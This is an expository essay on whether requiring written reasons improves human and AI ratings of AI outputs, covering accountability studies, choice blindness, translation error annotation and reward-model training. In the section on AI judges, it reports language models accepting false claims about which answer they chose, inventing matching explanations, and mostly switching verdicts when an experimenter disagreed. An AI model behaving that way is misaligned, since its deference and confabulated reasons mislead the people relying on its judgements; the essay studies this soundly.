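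The timing of a request for reasons matters because people tend to defend opinions they already hold. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock had participants read evidence from a murder case and judge whether the defendant was guilty. Participants gave too much weight to the evidence they read first if they didn't expect to justify their judgement, or if they learned they would have to only after reading all the evidence. Those who knew from the start showed no such bias. Evaluators who are unexpectedly asked for reasons at the end of a task may therefore defend their ratings instead of reconsidering them.

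If people know what their audience wants to hear, they can satisfy it by agreeing. An evaluator who knows that a developer hopes the new version of its chatbot will win can prepare for questions simply by choosing that version. Hiding which system wrote each answer removes this option. Evaluators should also know that a reviewer will look at how they used the evidence, not how often they agree with others. Otherwise they may try to guess the majority view.

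Accountability can make people try harder without improving their judgements. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant information. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, as if they weakened the useful evidence, and this effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their predictions. Evaluators who expect to be questioned might also give weight to harmless details of an AI answer, because ignoring them would look careless.

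### When analysing reasons makes judgements worse

The best-known evidence against asking for reasons comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), in which 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others answered questions on an unrelated subject. The ratings of students who wrote reasons had an average correlation of 0.11 with the trained tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

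Wilson and Schooler argue that people often can't say exactly what makes one jam better than another, so they write down whatever comes to mind. A student might mention that a jam is chunky because that is easy to say, then lower the rating to match. The students in Sieck and colleagues' study seem to have done the same when they compared stories.

In a second experiment, students chose between university courses. One group analysed the reasons for their preferences, and another considered how every piece of information about every course affected their choice. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than those of students who did neither. The students who considered everything also distinguished less between the courses, because nearly every course had some good points and some bad ones. This may help explain why, in *JudgmentBench*, scoring outputs against a list of criteria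 recovered their order of quality less well than choosing between them.

A student who disagrees with professional tasters about jam may not be wrong, and the same doubt applies to many judgements of AI outputs. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate AI answers often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent evaluators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They didn't test the effect of asking for reasons. But if an evaluator has no settled preference, asking for reasons may help create one, and there is no correct rating we could use to tell whether the result is better.

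The jam and web-page results are compatible because the tasks differ. A web page about rescue dogs contains sentences that settle whether it is relevant, and a worker who has to copy one must look for it. Most errors in that task probably came from reading too little. The students had already tasted the jams, so writing about them added no new evidence and only changed which parts of the experience they thought about.

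Requiring reasons should therefore improve ratings most when the evidence is in the output or in a source evaluators can check, when they can easily put that evidence into words, and when they would otherwise rush. An example is checking whether the chatbot gave the tenant the right deadline. Requiring reasons is more likely to make ratings worse when attentive evaluators judge an overall impression, such as which of two poems is more moving or which synthetic voice sounds more natural. Many AI answers call for both kinds of judgement. An evaluator who must explain a preference between two letters to a landlord may check the legal facts more carefully but give too much weight to an awkward phrase.

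For judgements of overall impression, researchers can collect the rating first and ask for reasons afterwards, but evaluators who expect the question may start choosing the rating that is easiest to explain. Asking for reasons on a random sample of outputs doesn't remove the problem if evaluators can't predict which ones will be sampled, because they may prepare reasons for all of them.

### Marking errors before scoring a translation

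Machine translation has the largest body of ratings that include a simple form of reason. In error span annotation, which Kocmi and colleagues tested, evaluators highlight minor and major errors before scoring the translation out of 100.

The researchers compared the scores with an expert panel's assessment of the same translations, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order. Scoring without highlights had a correlation of 0.209 with the panel. Two groups that highlighted errors before scoring had correlations of 0.227 and 0.250. This improvement is small and could be because different people did the scoring without highlights.

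When the researchers replaced the evaluators' scores with ones calculated from the number and severity of the highlighted errors, the correlations fell to 0.170 and 0.236. The evaluators' own scores must have reflected things they didn't highlight, or differences in how much they thought each error mattered.

It is unknown whether highlighting makes evaluators agree more than plain scoring does, because Kocmi and colleagues had no agreement data for plain scoring. They compared error span annotation with a more detailed method in which specialists also assign each error to a category. The correlation between two groups' scores was 0.48 for error span annotation and 0.28 for the detailed method, although the two groups using the detailed method worked with different software. When the same people repeated the task two months later, error span annotation was more consistent on one measure (0.40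 against 0.19) and less consistent on another (0.15 against 0.21).

The evidence on time has the same gap. Error span annotation took an average of 34 seconds per passage and the detailed method took 49 seconds, so highlighting errors was faster than categorising them. The researchers had no times for plain scoring, so it is unclear how much longer highlighting takes than giving a simple score.

The method has nevertheless become standard in WMT, the field's main annual evaluation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, used it for all but two of the language pairs that people judged. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the 2026 evaluation covered 48 systems, and evaluators judged 102,060 items and highlighted 561,481 errors, about 5.5 per item. They marked each error's severity but not its category.

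For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to use a version of the method that shows several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested this in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) with professional translators on English-to-Japanese translations. Seeing three translations together reduced the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, since evaluators didn't have to reread the original each time. The average difference between two people's scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17.

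Evaluators also highlighted fewer errors when they saw three translations together, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, so part of the time saved may have come from marking less. They were no more consistent with their own earlier scores. Everyone in the experiment highlighted errors, so it shows how to collect this kind of reason in less time, but not whether collecting it improves the scores.

Even professional evaluators leave many errors unmarked. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared error span annotation with a more intensive method that used highly skilled translators. The highlights from WMT covered only 21% of the errors that the intensive method found, and those from the researchers' own use of error span annotation covered 52%. The intensive method found 90% of the errors highlighted at WMT, so most highlighted errors seem to be real, but a translation with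 no highlights can contain many mistakes. Highlighting may improve scores by keeping errors in view, but only for errors the evaluator notices.

### The missing experiment on AI outputs

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to rate language-model outputs with or without written reasons and then compared the accuracy of their ratings. Recent translation evaluations come close in that many of the systems they test are general-purpose language models such as Gemini and Claude, but the evaluations have no group of raters who give only scores.

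A useful experiment would need outputs with known faults, such as legal answers in which the researchers had changed some of the deadlines. It could assign evaluators at random to four groups:

| | Evaluators expect no follow-up | Evaluators expect to justify some ratings to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating only** | Ordinary rating | Effect of expecting a check |
| **Rating with written reason** | Effect of writing a reason | Effect of both |

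Researchers would have to assign people to groups before describing the task, and pay them by the hour so that writing reasons didn't reduce their earnings. They would also have to report how many people left each group, since a group could look more accurate only because its least careful members had left. To test whether giving reasons makes some ratings worse, they could include outputs that people judge mainly by overall impression, such as short poems already ranked by experienced readers.

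The comparison between the two rating-only groups matters most for cost. If people become just as accurate when they only expect to justify a few ratings, researchers who need only better ratings could question evaluators about a small random sample instead of paying to collect a reason for every output.

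## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Having to write a reason can make an evaluator more careful even if that reason didn't decide the rating. Suppose an evaluator rates the answer to the tenant 2 out of 5 and writes, "The legal deadline is 30 days, not 60." The answer did get the deadline wrong, but its hint about damage may have annoyed the evaluator far more. If so, a developer who corrects only the deadline will make the chatbot more accurate but hardly improve its ratings.

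### Stockings and faces

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected them when asked. Position could also sway evaluators who compare two AI answers side by side without their stated reasons revealing it.

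Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their judgements by working out what would plausibly lead someone to them, not by observing what caused them. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect, so those who had read it in the scene had probably relied on a common-sense theory too.

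According to this account, people report a cause correctly when it is noticeable and sounds like a good reason. A wrong legal deadline meets both conditions if the evaluator knows the law. Other influences are easier to misreport. Oliveira and colleagues found that the number of references in a chatbot's answer affected evaluators' satisfaction, even when the answer's credibility was questionable. An evaluator impressed by a long list of references might sincerely write that the answer is "well researched".

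Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong about their reasons, so their studies can't show how often people misreport them in general. The stockings study also compares groups, so it shows that position affected many people, but not that any particular person gave a false reason.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when an individual's stated reasons are not the real ones. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

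Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting every swap they mentioned or identified afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. People explained the choices they hadn't made with as much detail and confidence as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had chosen, such as by praising her smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn. Among those who missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed one.

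### The same trick with AI answers

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness in people who were comparing AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better response in 20 pairs from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

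This produced 200 swaps. Participants pointed out 18 of them, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 people never reported one. Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described:

| What the justification did | Number of swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the rejected response on the page | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the rejected response had a list |
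| Described the response the person had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | A comment about details of Columbus's plans that appeared only in the chosen response |
| Gave generic praise | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response which explained that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, that people associated it with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The justification page showed the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky "aside from the moon and the sun". That response doesn't mention Venus or explain the name, and it wrongly implies that the sun appears in the night sky.

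The participant didn't object, and praised the response for giving "specific and accurate information" about how bright the object is. This can't have been why they chose the first response, which didn't compare Venus with the sun or moon. They must have found the reason on the justification page, after making their choice.

Only 21% of the justifications clearly came from the wrong response. The 69 comments that matched the original choice may well have been honest. Some of those participants may have noticed the swap and ignored it, while others may have written from memory. The generic comments fit either response, so they can't show whether the person invented a reason. The 91% figure is the share of swaps that nobody mentioned, which is much higher than the share of reasons that were demonstrably false.

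### Silence, weak preferences and memory

The 91% figure is also less certain than it looks. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, but this treats the 200 swaps as independent when each person contributed four. Language models did most of the sorting. They agreed perfectly on which justifications pointed out a swap, but deciding which response a comment described was harder. Another set of models reviewed the comments attributed to the rejected response and moved 13 to other categories.

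The design made swaps easy to miss. The justification page never showed the two responses together, so participants had to remember which one they had picked, and the page offered no obvious way to report a mistake. Many evaluation websites keep both answers on the screen, where a swap would be easier to spot.

Many participants may not have strongly preferred either response. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the people who labelled the dataset about 63% of the time, so many of the pairs were probably close calls. Someone who barely prefers one response has little reason to remember it or to object when the computer displays the other.

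Some people also notice a swap and say nothing. In Wu's questionnaire after the task, nine people who hadn't reported any swap described what had happened. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 64 people chose between pictures on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to a little over half of the swaps at the time. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs. Participants picked out 135 of the 206 swaps they hadn't clearly objected to, or about 66%.

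Participants' pupils had also widened after swaps they didn't mention, which suggests surprise. People who felt more confident in a choice were more likely to object when the computer swapped it. But the results depended heavily on the pictures. Participants later identified 83% of the unmentioned swaps when the pictures were colour photographs, but only 29% when they were black-and-white faces, which were closer to the pictures in Johansson and colleagues' study.

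Identifying a swapped pair afterwards doesn't prove that a participant noticed the swap at the time. They may remember which picture they had to explain, see on a second look that they prefer the other one, and infer that the computer swapped them. Still, many participants described the swaps before the researchers revealed anything, so memory and guesswork are unlikely to explain the whole result.

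Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never objected to the wrong pictures. Nine of them said they had thought these were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. These people noticed the wrong pictures, but their reasons were no more genuine than if they hadn't, so some people will apparently justify any choice recorded as theirs.

These experiments show that a detailed and confident reason may have played no part in the choice. Researchers can't separate real reasons from invented ones by how convincing they sound. But none of the experiments shows that people invent reasons for choices nobody has tampered with. A person who makes up a reason for a choice they never made can still give the real reason for one they did.

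### When people can say what influenced them

People can sometimes report their reasons quite accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these answers with weights they had calculated from the choices.

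The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies predicted only 0.44. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

The researchers also tested whether people were just guessing from their own choices, as an outsider could. They paid other people to look at the choices and work out what had mattered. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The people who made the choices seem to have known something about those choices that observers couldn't see.

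Evaluators of AI answers have a harder task than the participants choosing homes, who had a table of features and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. An AI answer has no such table, so its length or tone may affect an evaluator who never thinks about either. Participants also summed up 100 choices, whereas an evaluator's written reason usually explains only one. A researcher could use the same method on evaluators who compare many answers, by asking them at the end how much accuracy, tone and length mattered and checking their replies against their choices.

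People seem to know less about influences they didn't intend. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested 727 people on 11 well-known biases, including anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls an estimate towards it. People's estimates of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at between 0.3 and 0.45. This shows far more awareness than the stockings study, which suggests people have none, but still too little for a researcher to rely on evaluators to report their own biases.

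People may report on their choices more accurately when someone helps them describe what they chose. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* repeated the photograph trick, but for some choices an expert guided participants through the description, and they then detected 80% of the swaps. Hiring an expert for each output would be too expensive in a study with thousands of AI outputs, and it is unclear whether a few written questions would work as well.

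The stockings study also faces a philosophical objection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might compare the fabrics, think the last pair looks finest and choose it. If the pair's position made its fabric look finer, the shopper has missed a cause but may still have described their thinking correctly. That description would help someone studying how evaluators think, but a developer who wants to know which changes would raise ratings also needs the cause.

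### Misleading fifteen AI judges

Using AI judges does not always avoid these problems. Wu tested 15 language models on 200 pairs of responses from the same dataset. Each model chose a response and explained why. Wu then congratulated the model on preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%.

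In one trial, the model DeepSeek-V3 chose Response B and criticised Response A as "unhelpful and repetitive". When then told that it had preferred A, the model praised A as focused and clear and criticised B for going off on a confusing tangent. Someone who read only the second explanation could not tell that it contradicted the model's original choice.

The models had an advantage over Wu's human participants because their original choice and explanation were still in the conversation. In another test, Wu first asked for only the letter of the chosen response. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false statement significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost always caught the error whether or not they had given an explanation. The paper's abstract reports the jump to over 50% but omits that most models showed no significant increase.

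Most models changed their choice when the experimenter disagreed with them. The experimenter's message correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of trials, a figure that covers 13 of the 15 models because a coding error affected the other two. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind current ones, so newer judges may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to reveal a preferred answer when asking a judge to explain its choice.

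AI judges can also cite the same feature as a reason for opposite verdicts. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes judges that praised a feature of a literary text under one authorship label and criticised it under the other. The feature hadn't changed, so it can't explain why the verdicts differed.

Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The second group said the accent had made them like him less, although his coldness had made them dislike the accent.

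### Reward models trained on swapped preferences

Wu's last experiments tested what happens to reward models when some of the recorded preferences are wrong. During training, a reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, r, than the rejected one by minimising

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 160,000 pairs and trained two small models on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

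Accuracy on pairs with the original labels barely changed when few training labels were wrong. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the larger model, when about 33% were. Wu warns that developers who look only at accuracy could miss this damage.

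But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the wrong preference. Suppose 80% of evaluators prefer response A to response B. The gap that best fits their choices is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or about 1.39. If 20% of the labels are swapped at random, the labels favor A in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the comparisons, and the best-fitting gap is ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. The gap has almost halved, but A still scores higher than B.

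In Wu's experiment, swapping 10% of the labels reversed the smaller model's preference on 11% of the test pairs, and swapping 30% reversed it on 20%. Errors were more harmful in close calls. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps reversed 40% of the model's preferences, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest gaps. The model also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

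Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. A reward model trained with half of its labels swapped did no better than picking at random, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. This is expected, because swapping a random half of the labels removes all information about which response people preferred. The bad model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more responses to choose from. This would happen with any scoring method, since the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, though Wu presents it as an illusion of progress.

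These experiments don't measure how much choice blindness damages real training data, and the 91% is not an error rate for human preferences. Wu's participants had already recorded their choices when the wrong response appeared, so missing the swap didn't change their votes. Ordinary evaluation websites also don't swap people's choices.

Influences that evaluators don't recognise are a more realistic danger. Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone hides factual errors from evaluators. They also report preliminary evidence that training a model on human preference scores makes its outputs disproportionately assertive. A developer who read only the evaluators' reasons might not anticipate this, because few people would write that they preferred an answer because it sounded confident.

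### Reports of causes and claims about the output

The comment "It misstates the date" can be read as a claim about the output or as a report of why the evaluator gave the rating. Anyone who can look up the date can check the claim, and if the date is wrong, the output needs correcting whether or not the error affected the rating. To test whether it did, researchers could correct the date in some copies of the output, leave it wrong in others, and compare the ratings.

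The justification in the "morning star" case fails as a report of the participant's reasons because it describes a response they hadn't chosen. The claim it makes is partly right, since Lucifer is an old name for Venus as it appears before sunrise, and Venus is the brightest natural object in the sky after the sun and moon. But the claim is a weak argument for the response, which doesn't answer the question of how Lucifer got the name. A checker could judge both the claim's accuracy and its strength as an argument without knowing which response the participant had preferred.

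Researchers can therefore still use rationales for many purposes:

| What the researcher wants to know | Can the reasons provide it? |
|---|---|
| What is wrong or right with an output | Yes, once someone has checked the claims |
| Whether a rating is defensible | Yes, if the claims are correct and serious enough to justify it |
| How good a case people can make for an output | Yes, because output rationales aren't meant to describe the evaluator's motives |
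| Which criteria people consider respectable reasons for a rating | Yes, though they may not apply those criteria |
| What caused a rating | Only as a guess to test |
| Which change would raise ratings | Only as a guess to test |

Generic praise is useless for any of these purposes, and it made up more than a third of the justifications on Wu's swapped trials. A comment such as "I like it" might be honest, but it contains nothing to check. Specific comments can also mislead if researchers attach them to the wrong output. The remark about Columbus fairly described the response the participant had chosen, but it would look like an error to someone checking it against the response on the page. Researchers should store each reason with the exact text the evaluator saw.

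Evaluators' claims about an output can be correct and still give a lopsided picture of it, because people write about what they notice and can easily put into words, as Wilson and Schooler's jam tasters probably did. If 60 out of 100 evaluators mention a wrong date and 10 mention a rude tone, the date didn't necessarily affect the ratings six times as much. Similarly, high rationale consistency means that an AI judge makes the same points as people, but different things may have influenced their ratings.

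Evaluators' reasons are still useful for guessing what influenced their ratings, since people are often partly right about this. To test such guesses for the answer to the tenant, a developer could write one version with the correct deadline, another without the hint about damage, and a third with both changes, then give these and the original to different groups of evaluators. If removing the hint raises ratings more than correcting the deadline does, the hint affected the ratings more, even if nearly everyone wrote about the deadline. The developer should correct the deadline regardless of its effect on ratings.

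## Asking people to make the case for an output

Hidden motives matter less for output rationales, which evaluators can write whether or not they agree with the output. A developer can use these rationales to find out whether an output that looks odd has a good defence, but a good defence is weak evidence that people understand the system.

Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant to send her landlord a paper letter, even though she has his phone number. An evaluator might give this advice a low score because it seems old-fashioned. If asked to defend the advice, the same evaluator might realise that a letter gives the tenant a dated record to show a court, and the developer would know not to change the advice.

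But people can defend wrong outputs. An evaluator who doesn't know that the legal deadline for returning a deposit is 30 days could defend an output that says 60, arguing that landlords need time to inspect the flat and get quotes for repairs.

### How much "defensible" says about "correct"

The value of a defence depends on how often people can defend wrong outputs. The following numbers are invented. Of 100 outputs, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and one evaluator tries to defend each. Readers find the defence reasonable for 72 of the right outputs and 12 of the wrong ones:

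| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defended** | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| **Not defended** | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Of the 84 defended outputs, 72 are right, or 86%. The developer could have expected 80% without asking anyone, so a defence raises the expected accuracy by only six percentage points. A missing defence is more informative, because half of the 16 undefended outputs are wrong. A developer who checked those 16 would find eight errors, compared with about three in 16 outputs chosen at random.

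If c is the share of all outputs that are right, r the share of right outputs that people can defend, and w the share of wrong outputs that they can defend, then

share of defended outputs that are right = c·r / (c·r + (1 − c)·w).

The result depends heavily on w, as two more invented cases show:

| Evaluators | Right outputs defended | Wrong outputs defended | Defended outputs that are right | Undefended outputs that are wrong |
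|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evaluators | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 86% | 50% |
| Skilled debaters | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Evaluators who must cite a source that supports the output | 64 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 97% | 53% |

The debaters can defend 95% of the right outputs and 95% of the wrong ones, so a successful defence is no evidence that an output is right. Requiring a source makes a defence much stronger evidence, but it leaves 16 right outputs undefended, perhaps because the evaluators couldn't find a source in time. Researchers can estimate r and w for their own evaluators by including some outputs that experts have already checked.

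### How a defence can persuade its writer

Making the case for an output can also change the evaluator's mind about it. Koehler's review of experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), found that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Koehler argues that they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. While doing so, they look for different information and weigh it differently, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. An evaluator defending the 60-day deadline might think about repair quotes instead of looking up the law.

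Handley-Miner and Young (2024), in *Does the process of explaining affect one's beliefs?*, tested this on 476 people across three studies using science headlines. In the first study, participants read 30 headlines. They either explained the reported finding, wrote down any thoughts about it, or retyped the headline. They also rated how likely it was to be true. The second study added ratings from a week earlier, and the third added people who only read the headlines. Explaining a headline led to higher ratings than any other task. Since writing down thoughts also takes effort, effort alone probably doesn't account for the difference.

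Believing a claim more strongly is an improvement when the claim is true. For an evaluator, the harm comes from defending wrong outputs, and a request to defend every output requires defending the wrong ones too.

Trying to explain a statement can also reveal how little it means. PsyPost's *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds* describes research in which people thought less of vague, deep-sounding statements after trying to explain them. According to the article, this may work only when people already know something about the topic or when the claim sounds suspicious. Neither condition holds when someone who has never studied tenancy law reads a confident answer about it.

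Researchers who want both a rating and a defence of an output should collect the rating first or, safer still, use different people for the two tasks.

### Asking for reasons against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that listing reasons against their answers can make people less overconfident. In the first experiment, 68 people answered questions such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the chance that each of their answers was right. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten others, they first listed every reason they could find for and against both possible answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 9.1 percentage points without the lists and by 2.8 points with them.

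A second experiment tested which reasons mattered. People chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, then estimated the chance that they were right. The researchers compared these estimates with the same people's estimates on questions where they gave no reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between people's confidence and the share of answers they got right at that level of confidence, so lower is better.

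| Reason requested | People analysed | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons | Calibration error without reasons | Calibration error with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the chosen answer | 66 | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Against the chosen answer | 55 | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 68 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

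Only the people who argued against their answer had a statistically significant improvement in calibration, and the paper concludes that the improvement comes from giving contrary reasons. But calibration error fell by the same 0.006 among people who gave one reason for their answer and one against it, so the evidence that asking for both doesn't work is weak.

People also struggled to argue against themselves. The researchers excluded 11 of the original 66 people in the "against" group because they wrote only or mostly reasons supporting their answer. When people gave one reason for their answer and one against it, the reason against often just qualified the reason for. Similarly, an evaluator who must add an objection after defending an output may write, for example, "It could have been a little clearer."

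Writing a supporting reason didn't make people more confident, perhaps because they had already thought of one when they chose the answer. This offers little reassurance about output rationales, because an evaluator who defends an answer they consider wrong has to come up with new arguments, as the people explaining headlines did.

Asking people to think of reasons against a view seems to reduce bias more than asking them to be fair. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments, one on judging new evidence about social issues and one on testing impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested number influenced experts' estimates less when the experts listed arguments against it.

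Other professionals benefited less. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers predicted whether they would achieve their goals in a case, and those who listed reasons why they might fail were no better calibrated. In *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues asked Swedish judges whether a witness's earlier conviction for weapons offences damaged his credibility. Among professional judges, 79% of those who first gave reasons on both sides considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of the others. Among lay judges, the figures were 61% and 63%. Most judges gave the conviction no weight anyway, so there was little bias to remove.

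Asking evaluators for an objection after they have defended an output takes little effort, but researchers shouldn't rely on it to undo any effect the defence had on the evaluators' beliefs. They could instead ask a second person, who hasn't defended the output, to argue against it.

### Arguments written by a language model

AI systems can argue for their own answers, so evaluators increasingly see a ready-made defence of the answer they are judging. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such arguments affect judgements that need no expertise. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. The language model GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer.

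One question was where someone without a car could listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o's argument for this answer was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and its argument against was that many people share one.

People recruited online rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after seeing the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. This produced 3,000 ratings, which the researchers compared with 1,000 from an earlier study without arguments. Averaged over the two tests, the results were:

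| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

The arguments in favour made wrong answers look more plausible but correct answers look less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious implies that it is open to doubt. The gap in plausibility between correct and wrong answers shrank by at least a third whichever arguments people saw, even when they saw both sides.

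The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could explain part of the change. They can't explain why wrong answers scored almost a point higher with an argument in favour than with one against, because both of those sets of ratings came from the new study.

An argument can lead people to the right answer even when it relies on a false claim. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, had people answer questions before and after reading explanations from older language models. One question was whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a Black American cultural movement of the early twentieth century. According to the explanation, the movement began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. They counted this explanation as useful because people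 switched to the correct answer, "yes", although it dated the movement more than 200 years too early.

Such explanations rarely helped. About 18% of them turned a wrong majority answer into a right one on one set of questions, and about 15% did on another. For 35% of the explanations in the first set and 55% in the second, the majority answer was wrong after people read them. The paper calls these explanations misleading, but its count includes questions that people had already got wrong before reading.

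The effects that Palta and colleagues measured are a poor guide to how far evaluators would persuade themselves by defending AI outputs, because reading an argument differs from writing one. Readers judge the person or system behind an argument as well as the argument itself, and Tešić and Hahn found that an explanation raises belief partly by making its source seem more reliable. Writers have no such source to trust. They also have to search for an argument themselves and may not find one, whereas GPT-4o supplied an argument for every answer. On the other hand, people may be less critical of an argument they wrote themselves.

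If researchers show evaluators a system's own defence of its output, they should at least collect each evaluator's rating and output rationale first. Otherwise they may be measuring how well evaluators paraphrase the system's defence.

### Plausible reasons for a frog's moves

A plausible reason for an output can have little in common with the process that produced it, so people who defend an output may seem to understand the system's behavior even if they don't. *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) shows this using *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river full of logs.

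Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds while software transcribed the player's explanation, which the player could then correct. The researchers collected more than 2,000 moves with reasons and trained a neural network to write similar reasons for new moves. The network received the layout of the game, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left, but no information about how anyone had chosen the move.

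One version of the network used only the squares near the frog, and another used the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second's was that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side. Both sound like reasons a player would give, but the network produced them, not the player who made the move.

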